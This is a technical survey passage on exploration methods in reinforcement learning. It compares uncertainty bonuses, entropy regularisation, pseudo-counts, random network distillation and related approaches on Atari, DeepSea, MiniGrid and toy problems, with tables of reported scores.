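O'Donoghue also ran ERSAC with replay on 57 Atari games, five times each, against an actor-critic with replay. Both agents used the same values for the settings they had in common, which O'Donoghue had tuned for the baseline. The baseline needed about 1.8 times as many frames as ERSAC to reach its best median score, and the two agents used about the same amount of computation. ERSAC did better than the baseline on four of seven games known for hard exploration, with a large gain on Montezuma's Revenge.

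The plain actor-critic on DeepSea had no entropy term, so the gap between depths 14 and 100 measures the combined effect of entropy, the uncertainty bonus and the learned temperature. The gap alone is poor evidence that entropy regularisation fails there. But Tarbouriech and colleagues also give a limit of around 14 for soft Q-learning, which does use entropy. This limit and the arithmetic for random paths make it very likely that ERSAC needs its uncertainty bonus to succeed.

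It is less clear why ERSAC got further than the agent with a simple reward bonus, which reached depth 50 with the same ensemble. That agent lacked the entropy term and the learned temperature, and its bonus had a different form. Any of these three differences could explain the result.

On Atari the baseline did have an entropy bonus, with a fixed weight of 0.02. The 1.8-fold saving is therefore direct evidence that ERSAC's changes improve on ordinary entropy regularisation. The result does not show how much of the gain comes from the uncertainty bonus, because ERSAC also adjusted the entropy weight during training. To separate the two effects, O'Donoghue would have needed to test an agent with a learned entropy weight and no uncertainty bonus.

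Learning to predict rewards can improve a network's internal features. Both the plain and the ERSAC agents were trained on this extra task, so it gave ERSAC no advantage. The plain agent did not use the disagreement among its predictors.

### One temperature or many

Tarbouriech and colleagues, including O'Donoghue, took up his question of whether all states and actions should share one temperature. Their deep agent, VAPOR-lite, adds an uncertainty estimate σ(s,a) to the reward and weights each action's contribution to the entropy by σ(s,a). If the policy splits evenly between a new action with σ = 1 and a familiar one with σ = 0.01, the new action contributes 99% of the entropy term. Once σ is zero everywhere, both terms vanish and the agent optimises the ordinary objective.

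On the same 57 Atari games, VAPOR-lite reached the peak score of an actor-critic without entropy in about half the frames, and that of one with a fixed entropy weight of 0.01 in about two-thirds of the frames. A further test came closer to isolating the role of entropy by comparing four agents that all had an uncertainty bonus but differed in their entropy term: none, a fixed weight, ERSAC's single learned weight, or a weight for each action. The agent with a weight for each action did best, but the comparison with ERSAC doesn't fully isolate the entropy term, because ERSAC's bonus is σ²/(2τ) and the others' is σ.

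VAPOR-lite also solved DeepSea up to 100 rows, within 40,000 episodes. It multiplied its ensemble's disagreement by 3 on DeepSea but by 0.005 on Atari, a 600-fold difference. The overall scale of the uncertainty therefore still had to be set, even with different weights for each action.

Cassano and Sayed (2019), in *ISL*, had already attributed the failure of maximum-entropy methods at deep exploration to the shared temperature. They argued that to reach unknown states, an agent has to act almost deterministically where it is confident and explore where it is not. They replaced entropy with a regulariser that favours the action whose value is most uncertain. It has no effect in states where all actions are equally uncertain.

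ERSAC's results suggest that a shared temperature does not by itself prevent deep exploration. In the 20-row example, the bonus makes the policy nearly deterministic close to the untried corner and leaves it random elsewhere, with the same τ throughout. The drawback of sharing τ is that the agent still strays from the path in more than half of its episodes.

*MaxInfoRL* (2024) uses two temperatures, one for entropy and one for *information gain*, which measures how much the agent is expected to learn from an action. It tunes them separately because the two quantities usually differ in size. In ERSAC, a single number sets the weights of both entropy and the uncertainty bonus, so raising one weight lowers the other. This is only right if σ is on the scale that the theory assumes.

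Other methods use the same kind of uncertainty to make an agent cautious. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) presents an actor-critic that can either seek uncertain actions or avoid them. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the acronym ERSAC for an unrelated, cautious method that learns from a fixed dataset. It values the next state by the worst case within the agent's uncertainty, so uncertainty about an action lowers the action's estimated value. Caution is useful here because an agent that cannot collect new data cannot check whether an optimistic guess was right.

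## Montezuma's Revenge and the other Atari games

One of ERSAC's gains came on Montezuma's Revenge, for years the best-known test of exploration in deep reinforcement learning. The game belongs to the Arcade Learning Environment, a set of about 60 Atari 2600 games in which the agent sees the screen, picks joystick moves and receives changes in the score as reward. Agents usually hold each move for four frames, so the customary training budget of 200 million screen frames allows 50 million decisions.

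### Reaching the first key

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides an explorer through a pyramid whose first level has 24 rooms. In the first room, the explorer has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope and on to another ledge, climb down again, jump over a rolling skull, climb a third ladder and grab a key. The player loses a life if the explorer touches the skull or falls too far, and scores nothing until the explorer has the key. The explorer then has to go back and open one of two doors. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes the game's rewards as hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play.

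According to Burda and colleagues, a random agent in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. The room is therefore much easier for a random agent than a 50-row DeepSea grid. Many sequences of moves lead to the key, because the agent can pause or retrace its steps and still reach it. If only one sequence of 100 moves worked, an agent choosing at random among the 18 joystick moves would find the key about once in 10^125 attempts.

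Early deep agents scored almost nothing on Montezuma's Revenge. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) reports scores for two of them after 200 million frames. DQN explored with the simplest form of dithering, the *ε-greedy* rule, which picks a random action with a small probability ε. It averaged 0.02 points. A3C, which relied on an entropy bonus, averaged 0.06. The first key is worth 100 points, so A3C was picking it up about once in 1,700 episodes.

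At the random agent's rate, an agent should collect at least a hundred keys in 50 million decisions. So these agents probably did see the reward, but too rarely to learn from it. More training helped a PPO agent with a small entropy bonus, which averaged 2,497 points after Burda and colleagues trained it for about 2 billion frames. Several earlier agents had reached about the same score without any special exploration method.

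Average human players score 4,753 on Montezuma's Revenge, and agents passed that in 2018. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, cite a score of 400,000 for Go-Explore, a method from 2019. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. Montezuma's Revenge is still useful for finding out how much of the progress came from uncertainty bonuses.

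### Counting screens that never repeat

The count bonus, c/√n, needs a number of past visits. On Atari the agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice, so nearly every count is zero. Bellemare and colleagues got around this with a *density model*, which assigns a probability to any screen given the screens so far. Theirs shrinks each frame to 42 × 42 grey pixels in eight shades and predicts each pixel from a few of its neighbours. The bonus then takes four steps:

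1. The agent reaches a screen, and the model gives it probability ρ.
2. The model trains on that screen once and now gives it a higher probability, ρ′.
3. A model that simply counted would have ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1), where N is the number of visits to the screen and n is the total number of screens. Solving these two equations gives the *pseudo-count*, N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).
4. The agent adds 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01) to its reward for that step.

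The pseudo-count N̂ is large when seeing a screen once more barely raises the probability the model assigns to it. If the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.0011, N̂ is about 10 and the bonus is 0.016. If it rises only to 0.00101, N̂ is about 100 and the bonus is 0.005. A screen unlike any seen before has N̂ near 0 and a bonus of 0.5. Because the bonus is part of the reward, Bellman updates pass it back to earlier screens, as in the four-room corridor.

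Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The chicken had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were correctly higher for the starting position and grew roughly in line with the true counts, but were only a fraction of their size.

On Montezuma's Revenge, a DQN agent with this bonus reached 15 rooms within 50 million frames, against two for the same agent without it. The agent with the bonus averaged 2,461 points after 50 million frames and 3,439 after 100 million. Both agents learned partly from the full return of each episode. Without the full returns, the bonus still led to more exploration, but the value estimates soon deteriorated and the score fell.

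The agent in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) later improved on the pseudo-count agent at 50 million frames. The paper attributes the gain to extra optimism both when the agent chooses actions and when it estimates future value, which matters for actions it has never tried.

### The same bonus on top of entropy

Bellemare and colleagues also ran A3C with and without the bonus on 60 games, which is a fairly direct test of what an uncertainty bonus adds to entropy regularisation. A3C scored less than 50% better than random play on 15 games without the bonus and on 10 with it.

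| Game | A3C | A3C with pseudo-count bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.06 | 142.5 |
| Freeway | 0 | 27 |
| Kangaroo | 47 | 5,476 |
| Zaxxon | 121 | 7,956 |
| Time Pilot | 7,417 | 3,816 |
| H.E.R.O. | 32,613 | 15,077 |
| Up N Down | 34,363 | 8,706 |

The bonus hurt about as often as it helped. Plain A3C had the best score of the three agents on 26 games, A3C with the bonus on 24 and DQN on 8.

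Part of the gain on Montezuma's Revenge depended on whether losing a life ended the episode during training. The score of 142.5 comes from agents for which it did. When the episode continued after a lost life, the agent with the bonus averaged 1,127. Ending the episode also cuts off future bonuses, which probably discourages risky jumps into new places.

Dithering methods can perform very differently on the same game. On Freeway, A3C scored 0, but DQN scored 31 with no bonus. One likely reason is that the chicken has to keep moving up for a long time to score. A policy close to uniform moves up and down about equally often, whereas an ε-greedy agent mostly repeats whichever action its network happens to rate highest, which is sometimes "up".

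### Predicting a random network

Pseudo-counts need a density model, which is hard to run across many copies of a game at once. Burda and colleagues replaced it with a prediction task that has no purpose except to measure familiarity. In random network distillation (RND), the method that PC-PG and VBE also competed against, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. Before training, it creates a *target* network with random weights, which turns a screen into a list of numbers. These weights never change.
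2. It trains a second network, the *predictor*, to output the same numbers for the screens it visits.
3. After each step, the bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs on the new screen.
4. It divides the bonus by a running estimate of how much the bonus returns vary. Otherwise the bonus would be on a different scale in every game and at every stage of training.
5. It learns one value estimate for the game's score and another for the bonuses, adds the two advantages together with the score weighted twice as heavily, and updates its policy with PPO.

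The error falls with repeated visits because a neural network predicts better on inputs similar to those it has trained on. Burda and colleagues tested this by training the predictor mostly on images of handwritten zeros, with some images of another digit mixed in. The more images of the second digit it trained on, the lower its error on new images of that digit. In principle the predictor could learn to copy the target everywhere, which would remove the bonus even on new screens, but this did not happen with ordinary training. The target is also a fixed function of the screen, so chance events in the game don't by themselves keep the error high.

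RND is closely related to the randomised prior functions that Bootstrapped DQN uses on DeepSea. If an ensemble with random priors is trained to predict zero everywhere, each member must learn to cancel its own fixed random network. Each output of RND's predictor likewise learns to match one output of a fixed random target network, so RND's prediction error resembles the disagreement of such an ensemble.

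The two value estimates let the agent treat the two kinds of reward differently. The bonus stream continues past "game over", so an agent that dies on the way to a new room loses only the time needed to play back to that point. The score stream stops at "game over", because otherwise the agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose and repeat. When both streams stopped at the end of an episode, a single value estimate did slightly better than two.

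Burda and colleagues compared RND with PPO alone. Their default settings gave both agents an entropy bonus with weight 0.001.

| Game | PPO | PPO with RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

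Most of the RND runs used 1.97 billion frames, about twenty times as many as the pseudo-count agent needed to score 3,439. With 1,024 copies of the game and 16 billion frames, RND's average score on Montezuma's Revenge rose to 10,070.

An agent trained only on the bonus, without the game score, also did well on Montezuma's Revenge. One run found 21 rooms, and four runs out of five reached a best return of 6,700. The agent scored because collecting keys earns points, and it needed keys to open doors and reach new rooms.

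RND did not solve the first level reliably. The level has four keys and six doors, and two of the doors block the way to the last room. Each key opens only one door, so the agent has to leave two easier doors shut, even though opening them would earn points immediately. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus gave too little incentive to save keys, and that the agent only rarely found this strategy by chance. They conclude that RND can handle short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not decisions that the agent must coordinate over a long time.

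### Novelty within an episode, and saved states

Never Give Up (Badia et al., DeepMind, 2020) combines RND with a second measure of novelty, which compares the current screen with those the agent has already seen in the same episode and resets when the episode ends. The agent therefore keeps moving to new places within an episode even after RND's error has faded. This comparison is only loosely a measure of uncertainty, because it rewards the agent for visiting places it may already know well from earlier episodes. Never Give Up learns a family of policies with different weights on novelty, including one with zero weight. Agent57 adds a controller that learns which of these policies to run as training goes on.

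Go-Explore, by Ecoffet and co-workers, explores mainly by returning to saved states. It groups similar screens into cells and keeps a saved game for each cell it has reached. It picks a cell, favouring those it has seldom visited, loads the saved game and plays random moves from there, saving the game at any new cell it reaches. A later phase trains a policy to reproduce the best runs without loading saved games.

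Random moves work in Go-Explore because each run starts at the frontier of what the agent has reached, so the agent only has to find the next short stretch by luck. PC-PG gains the same advantage by running an old policy to the frontier. Go-Explore uses visit counts to pick a cell, which is a mild form of directed exploration, but it adds no bonus to the return. The original method needs a simulator that can save and reload states, a weakness that a later version avoided by training a policy to return to the chosen cell.

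### One learner and sixty games

The studies behind these scores differ in bonus, learning algorithm, network and amount of training. Ali Taïga and colleagues held everything but the exploration method fixed. They used Rainbow, a successor to DQN that learns from several steps of reward at a time, predicts a distribution of returns and replays surprising transitions more often. They trained each agent five times per game, for 200 million frames each time. The game randomly repeated the previous action a quarter of the time so that the agent could not memorise a sequence of actions.

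They compared ε-greedy exploration with four bonuses: two kinds of pseudo-count, RND, and ICM, which rewards the agent for errors in predicting the effects of its own actions. The agents with bonuses also used ε-greedy. As was customary, they tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and kept those settings for the other games. The table covers the seven games that researchers class as hardest to explore. Its pseudo-count column uses the density model of Bellemare and colleagues.

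| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-count | RND | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 5,199 | 2,796 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 19,422 | 26,364 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,246 | 1,333 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,555 | 1,556 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,684 | 1,470 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 |
| Pitfall! | −5.3 | −6.5 | −1.8 | −35.9 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, the bonuses raised scores by several thousand points, and RND did no better than the older pseudo-counts. On the other six games, no bonus clearly beat ε-greedy, which was well ahead on Gravitar.

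The bonuses did no better on the rest of the suite. In the scores that Ali Taïga and colleagues list for all 60 games, RND finished above ε-greedy on 25, below it on 34 and level on one. Most margins were small, but RND scored 2,675 to ε-greedy's 12,578 on Chopper Command, 22,559 to 38,976 on Up N Down, and 56,794 to 44,143 on Yars' Revenge. Only NoisyNets improved on ε-greedy across the suite. It has no bonus and instead adds learned amounts of random noise to the network's weights. It scored 2,435 on Montezuma's Revenge, less than half of RND's score.

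The choice of tuning game could explain this, since settings that suit Montezuma's Revenge might make an agent explore too much elsewhere. Ali Taïga and colleagues therefore retuned the pseudo-count and RND agents on five easier games. Scores on those five rose, but results on the other games hardly changed. Ali Taïga and colleagues also extended some runs to a billion frames. The extra data did not help on the hard games, except for RND on Montezuma's Revenge, and some scores fell.

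Rainbow's replay may already do part of what an uncertainty bonus does. If an agent reaches a reward once by luck, it can replay that transition many times and learn from it without a bonus drawing it back. The scores on Venture and Private Eye fit this explanation. PPO with an entropy bonus scored 0 and 105 on these games after about 2 billion frames, which made RND look essential, but Rainbow with ε-greedy scored 1,592 and 26,039 in a tenth of the frames. RND's advantage over PPO on these two games is therefore poor evidence that they need an uncertainty bonus, though it is still evidence that an entropy bonus did badly on them.

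The comparison is not quite fair to RND. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, notes that its agents used only RND's bonus and left out other techniques critical to RND's original score. These presumably include the separate value estimate for the bonuses. The agents learned a single value from score plus bonus, so a badly scaled bonus distorted their objective. ERSAC, by contrast, learned faster across 57 games, with a bonus that shrinks along with a learned temperature. These results suggest that adding a fixed bonus to a strong learner's reward helps on a few games and hurts somewhat on about as many others.

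### When random play is informative enough

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) asked why agents that explore at random succeed as often as they do. They listed every state, move and reward in 155 deterministic problems: 67 from Atari, 55 from Procgen (a set of arcade-style games with generated levels) and 33 from MiniGrid. Episodes lasted 10 to 200 steps. PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps on 95 of the problems, and DQN did so on 117.

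Complete tables made it possible to compute each action's value assuming the agent plays uniformly at random afterwards. On 104 of the 155 problems, always taking the action with the highest such value was optimal. PPO solved 80 of those 104 problems, but only 15 of the other 51.

Random play can be enough to identify the right first action even when the reward is delayed. On the 20-step path from the policy-gradient section, each step has one correct action out of four, and a mistake can't be undone. Suppose the agent earns a point for each correct step but receives all its points at the end. If it takes the right first action and then plays at random, it averages about 1.33 points. If it takes a wrong first action, it gets none, so a few tries are enough to tell the two apart. But if the only reward is for finishing the path, the right first action followed by random play succeeds about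 once in 275 billion tries.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a measure with a simple algorithm called GORP. At the current step, GORP tries every possible sequence of the next k actions, follows each with random play to the end of the episode, and repeats this m times. It then fixes the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. For episodes of T steps with A actions, the total cost is T²A^k·m steps. They write this as T²A^H, where

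H = k + log_A m

and H, at the best choice of k and m, is the *effective horizon*. On the path with a reward only at the end, H is about 20, the full length, give or take a small correction. With a point per correct step it is only a few steps.

The first 50 steps of Freeway have an effective horizon of at most 10.2. PPO and DQN each solved them in under 1.5 million steps, while the worst-case bound for problems of that length is about 10^25 steps. Across the problems PPO solved, the bound based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with PPO's actual learning time, compared with 0.26 for the systematic exploration bound, which depends on the number of states and actions.

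Computing the measure requires a full table of the game, and the measure doesn't account for an agent's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. The original analysis covers only deterministic problems, but *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends it to games with randomness.

### Which games gain from a bonus

The MiniGrid results show where directed exploration has room to help. In DoorKey the agent must find a key and unlock a door to reach a goal, and in MultiRoom it must pass through a chain of rooms. The last three columns give the steps that suffice in theory for systematic exploration with R-MAX, the steps that suffice for random exploration with GORP, and the steps PPO needed. The state counts follow from the R-MAX bound.

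| Map | States | R-MAX bound | Random-exploration bound | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom, 2 rooms | 61 | 37,000 | 780,000 | 36,000 |
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 9,250 | 5.6 million | 1.3 billion | 835,000 |
| MultiRoom, 4 rooms | 5,700 | 3.4 million | 2 × 10^17 | not within 5 million |
| MultiRoom, 6 rooms | 11,200 | 6.7 million | 2 × 10^23 | not within 5 million |
| DoorKey, 16 × 16 | 358,000 | 215 million | 10^15 | not within 5 million |

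The four-room map has fewer states than the 8 × 8 DoorKey map, yet PPO solved DoorKey and failed on the four rooms. A bonus helps most on maps like the four-room one, where there are few states but random play after a good move almost never ends in reward. It adds little on 8 × 8 DoorKey, where PPO already needed far fewer steps than the systematic method's guarantee. The 16 × 16 map is hard for both PPO and systematic exploration, which has to cover 358,000 states. Real games have even more states, so a bonus helps there only if its measure of novelty groups them sensibly.

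Laidlaw and colleagues used one fixed layout for each map, whereas MiniGrid normally generates a new layout for every episode. With new layouts, a bonus based on visit counts over the whole of training is either high for every position or, if it treats all the maps as alike, low for every position. In both cases, it doesn't help the agent choose where to go next. A bonus that resets each episode, like the second part of Never Give Up, still rewards the agent for leaving the first room.

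Henaff and co-workers (2023) compared per-episode and lifetime bonuses on tasks that include MiniHack, a set of small dungeons built on the game NetHack. Per-episode bonuses did best when episodes had little in common, and lifetime bonuses did best when episodes shared more structure. Combining the two was most robust. MADE's results on MiniGrid also show that a well-designed bonus can help on generated maps.

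Craftax, introduced by Matthews and co-workers in 2024, is a much harder test. It generates a large world for each episode, and the agent has to gather materials, make tools, fight and descend through a series of dungeons. In Matthews and co-workers' first experiments, neither lifetime nor per-episode bonuses led to significant progress. Unlike Montezuma's Revenge, Craftax rewards many early achievements, so the main difficulty is mastering a long list of skills rather than finding a first reward. A bonus for reaching unfamiliar states does little to teach those skills.

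## A noisy screen and an unknown alarm: when a bonus pays for nothing learned

An uncertainty bonus is supposed to shrink as the agent learns, but some popular bonuses, most famously prediction error, measure something that learning cannot remove. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments. Each agent trained a network to predict features of the next screen from the current screen and the agent's action, and the agent's only reward was the network's squared error.

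This worked surprisingly well. With one choice of features, the agents outscored random play on 75% of 48 Atari games, even though they never saw the score. Another agent found 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. A third test used a 3D maze of nine rooms, with a single reward in the room farthest from the start. PPO alone never found the goal, but in most runs PPO with the bonus learned to reach it every time.

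The researchers then tested a common thought experiment, the *noisy TV*, by adding a television to the maze and an action that switched it to a random channel. Since the agent can't predict the next channel, the bonus for changing it never runs out. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long enough training.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the prediction-error bonus and the noisy-TV problem to Schmidhuber's work in 1991, along with the first remedy, which was to reward the agent for reducing its error rather than for the error itself. A later remedy is to predict only features that help identify the agent's own action, so that the agent ignores things like leaves moving in the wind. This fails when the agent holds the television's remote control, because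 its actions then affect what appears on the screen.

### What the error is made of

Suppose the television shows a white or a black screen at random, and the agent starts out believing that every chance of white between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Whenever it has seen equal numbers of white and black screens, however many that is, its best forecast for the next one is 50/50. The expected squared error is then 0.25, and the *surprise*, minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the screen that appeared, is one bit.

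*Information gain* is the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about how the environment works. The agent can compute its expected value before acting:

expected information gain = H[next observation] − average of H[next observation, if the odds were known]

The first term is the entropy of the agent's forecast, and the second is the part that would remain if it knew the odds.

| Screens seen | Expected squared error | Part due to not knowing the odds | Expected information gain |
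|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.28 bits |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.019 | 0.058 bits |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.0024 | 0.0070 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.000025 | 0.00007 bits |

For an ensemble of neural networks, the expected information gain is the disagreement among its members' forecasts. If they all forecast 50/50, the bonus is zero, even though none of them can predict the screen.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) builds the same contrast into a 30 × 30 grid. Every cell in the left half can be learned, while every visit to a cell in the right half shows 200 freshly randomised black or white pixels. Even a perfect model has an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, on the right. A bonus based on the size of the error therefore favours the right half forever, while the paper's proposed bonus, based on improvement, does not. It also matters whether the agent counts cells or pictures, because visits to a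 cell add up on both sides, but the same picture would almost never appear twice on the right. To separate these two kinds of novelty, the paper tests random network distillation with the agent's position as input and also with the pixels as input.

### Uneven noise in Mountain Car

Noise is a more serious problem when it varies from place to place. If it were equally strong everywhere, it would add about the same amount to every action's bonus and might do little harm. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested both cases on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. One version adds the same amount of noise to every move, and the other adds more at high speed and near the valley floor.

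They first drove the car at random and recorded three possible bonuses from the same ensemble of networks. Expected information gain fell towards zero in both versions. Prediction error and the entropy of the forecast levelled off well above zero, and the entropy was consistently higher with uneven noise.

Agents then pursued two of these bonuses, training their policy on ten 100-step sequences simulated in the learned model.

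| Bonus | Solved with uneven noise | Solved with even noise |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 18 of 20 runs | 17 of 20 runs |
| Entropy of the forecast | 8 of 20 runs | 10 of 20 runs |

All of these successes came within 1,000 steps, while a random policy did not solve the task even in 10,000. The gap under uneven noise is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller gap under even noise is less certain.

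A good measure of uncertainty was not enough by itself. When the noise was spread evenly, PPO agents that added either bonus to rewards they had already collected did no better than random driving in 1,000 steps. In separate maze tests, planning without a bonus helped little, and the large gains came from combining planning with a bonus.

Caron and colleagues also prove that the information-gain bonus vanishes as data accumulate, so that value estimates return to those of the original task. The proof assumes that the agent's prior does not rule out the truth and that the noise has the same spread everywhere, so it doesn't cover the uneven version of Mountain Car, although the bonus vanished there too.

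### The alarm

An agent can learn the television's odds, but in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) study a display whose odds the agent knows from the start. The display is part of a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring.

The agent's first action permanently selects one of two modes. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then goes blank. If it plays, the display stays on, but the agent isn't told whether the alarm will ever ring. In both modes, display steps then alternate with alarm steps, which show whether the alarm is ringing now. When the display is on, the agent's button determines which of two digits appears, and a fair coin determines which of two colours it has.

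The agent loses no information by skipping the inspection, because it could imitate the display by tossing its own coin. If it stops playing, however, it gives up information about the alarm, because the silence so far is compatible with both a late alarm and no alarm.

Suppose the agent assigns probability 1/2 to "never", 1/4 to the first alarm step, 1/8 to the second and so on. The table compares the total bonus in each mode. The count bonus covers 64 steps, and the others use a discount factor of 0.9.

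| Bonus | Inspect | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of what the agent has seen | at most 16.6 | at least 19.5, holding one button |
| Surprise | 2.7 bits | 8.0 bits |
| Empowerment, after the first step | 0 | 4.7 bits |
| Information gain | 1.7 bits | 1.3 bits |

The count bonus here is 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times the agent has already seen the same symbol. After an inspection, almost every symbol is the same blank, so the bonus shrinks faster than it would without one. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises this bonus over 64 or more steps skips the inspection.

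A surprise bonus favours playing because the coloured coin adds one bit at every display step, forever. Both modes give two bits of surprise on the first step, so that step doesn't distinguish them, even though one of the bits from inspecting is the answer about the alarm and both bits from playing are noise.

*Empowerment* measures how much the agent's actions can influence a later observation. An active display gives one bit of empowerment because it responds to the buttons, while a blank display doesn't respond and gives none. An agent rewarded for either surprise or empowerment skips the inspection at every discount factor below 1.

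Inspecting yields more information gain than playing at every discount factor below 1 and over every finite number of steps, because the inspecting agent learns sooner. Without discounting, over an endless run, both yield two bits. After ten silent alarm steps, an agent that plays gives a later alarm a probability of only about 1 in 1,000, so on average it eventually learns almost everything.

How much the agent loses by playing therefore depends on how its policy is judged. Viteri and colleagues judge a policy by its worst case over all possible delays. However long the agent waits, some delay is longer, so by this standard it can never do better than guess the answer to the inspection. Judged by its own beliefs, the agent is nearly certain after ten alarm steps. The two standards agree if the number of possible environments is finite and the agent gives each a nonzero probability. Total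 information gain then always ranks a strictly more informative policy higher, even without discounting.

Other measures of belief change can fail even in a finite case. Suppose an environment depends on four unknown bits. One first action reveals all four at once, while another leads to three being revealed one at a time and the fourth never. If the bonus is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, learning all four bits at once earns 1.875, because the true possibility rises from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen fall to 0. Learning a single bit earns 1, because half of the probability moves from the possibilities it rules out to those that remain. The second route therefore earns 3, more than the first, even though it reveals less. Information gain ranks them correctly, giving 4 bits to the first and 3 to the second.

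These results apply to agents that maximise their bonus exactly and know the full list of possible environments. Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement in the evidence collected, but they prove that no algorithm can evaluate such a score for every computable policy. On 22 small planning problems, a simplified version of the score left smaller errors than an information-style bonus (the squared change in beliefs) in 18 cases and larger errors in two. Their earlier benchmark of the idea had produced no wins.

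### Spreading out over states

Entropy can also describe where the agent goes. If d(s) is the share of its time that a policy spends in state s, the *state-visitation entropy* is

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

Unlike action entropy, state-visitation entropy gives the agent a reason to take many consistent steps towards a place that random actions seldom reach. On a 20-row DeepSea grid, a uniformly random policy reaches the bottom-right cell in one episode out of 524,288 on average. The policy with the highest undiscounted state-visitation entropy makes all columns in a row equally likely, so it reaches that cell in one episode out of 20. MADE's regulariser, the sum of √d(s,a), works in a similar way.

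Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, showed how to find such a policy without any reward from the environment:

1. The agent starts with an arbitrary policy and estimates how often it visits each state.
2. It gives each state a reward of roughly −log d(s), so rarely visited states are worth more.
3. It finds a policy that is nearly optimal for these rewards and adds it to its collection with a small weight.
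4. It repeats the process with the visits of the whole collection.

At the start of a run, the agent draws one policy from the collection and follows it throughout, because blending the policies action by action can spread the agent less evenly than the original policies do on average. Hazan and colleagues prove that the collection comes within ε of the highest possible entropy after a number of rounds that grows roughly as the number of states divided by ε².

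*Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) compares state-visitation entropy (over states and actions) with *trajectory entropy*, the unpredictability of the agent's whole path. The policy with the highest trajectory entropy solves the same kind of equations as entropy-regularised soft Q-learning, with the randomness of the environment's transitions as the reward. If the transitions are deterministic, this policy is uniform. On a chain of 31 states where moves went the wrong way 10% of the time, it behaved almost like random play, while the policy with the highest visitation entropy spread its visits most evenly.

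The newer algorithm for maximising visitation entropy needs fewer episodes than the earlier method. One term in the earlier method's bound grows as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε can require 64 times as much data. The new method requires about four times as much. It still adds an uncertainty bonus on top of the reward for rare visits, because the agent can't spread out over an environment until it knows where its actions lead.

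Tiapkin and colleagues also found a statistical benefit of action entropy. With enough data to learn about the environment, an agent can solve an entropy-regularised task to within ε in a number of episodes that grows as 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for the ordinary task. But that solution is near-optimal for the regularised task, and making the entropy weight small enough to solve the ordinary task to the same accuracy brings the growth back to 1/ε².

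*Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk, Kamoski and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to compute a policy with high visitation entropy without repeatedly running the agent to estimate its visits. The tests so far are in deterministic grid worlds.

An agent can spread out over states without learning anything. Viteri and colleagues give an example with a start state and two others that the agent can never leave once it arrives. The action TEST leads to one of these two, and an unknown bit determines which one. The action RANDOM leads to either with equal probability, whatever the bit is. The agent therefore learns the bit by taking TEST but learns nothing from RANDOM, even though RANDOM spreads it evenly over the two states.

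If the agent chooses TEST with probability p, the time it spends away from the start splits between the two end states in the proportions (1 + p)/2 and (1 − p)/2, which are equal only when p = 0. At a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing RANDOM gives a state-visitation entropy of 0.95 nats, while always choosing TEST gives 0.33. The policy with the highest state-visitation entropy therefore never takes the test, and the agent stays in an end state without having learned anything about the bit.

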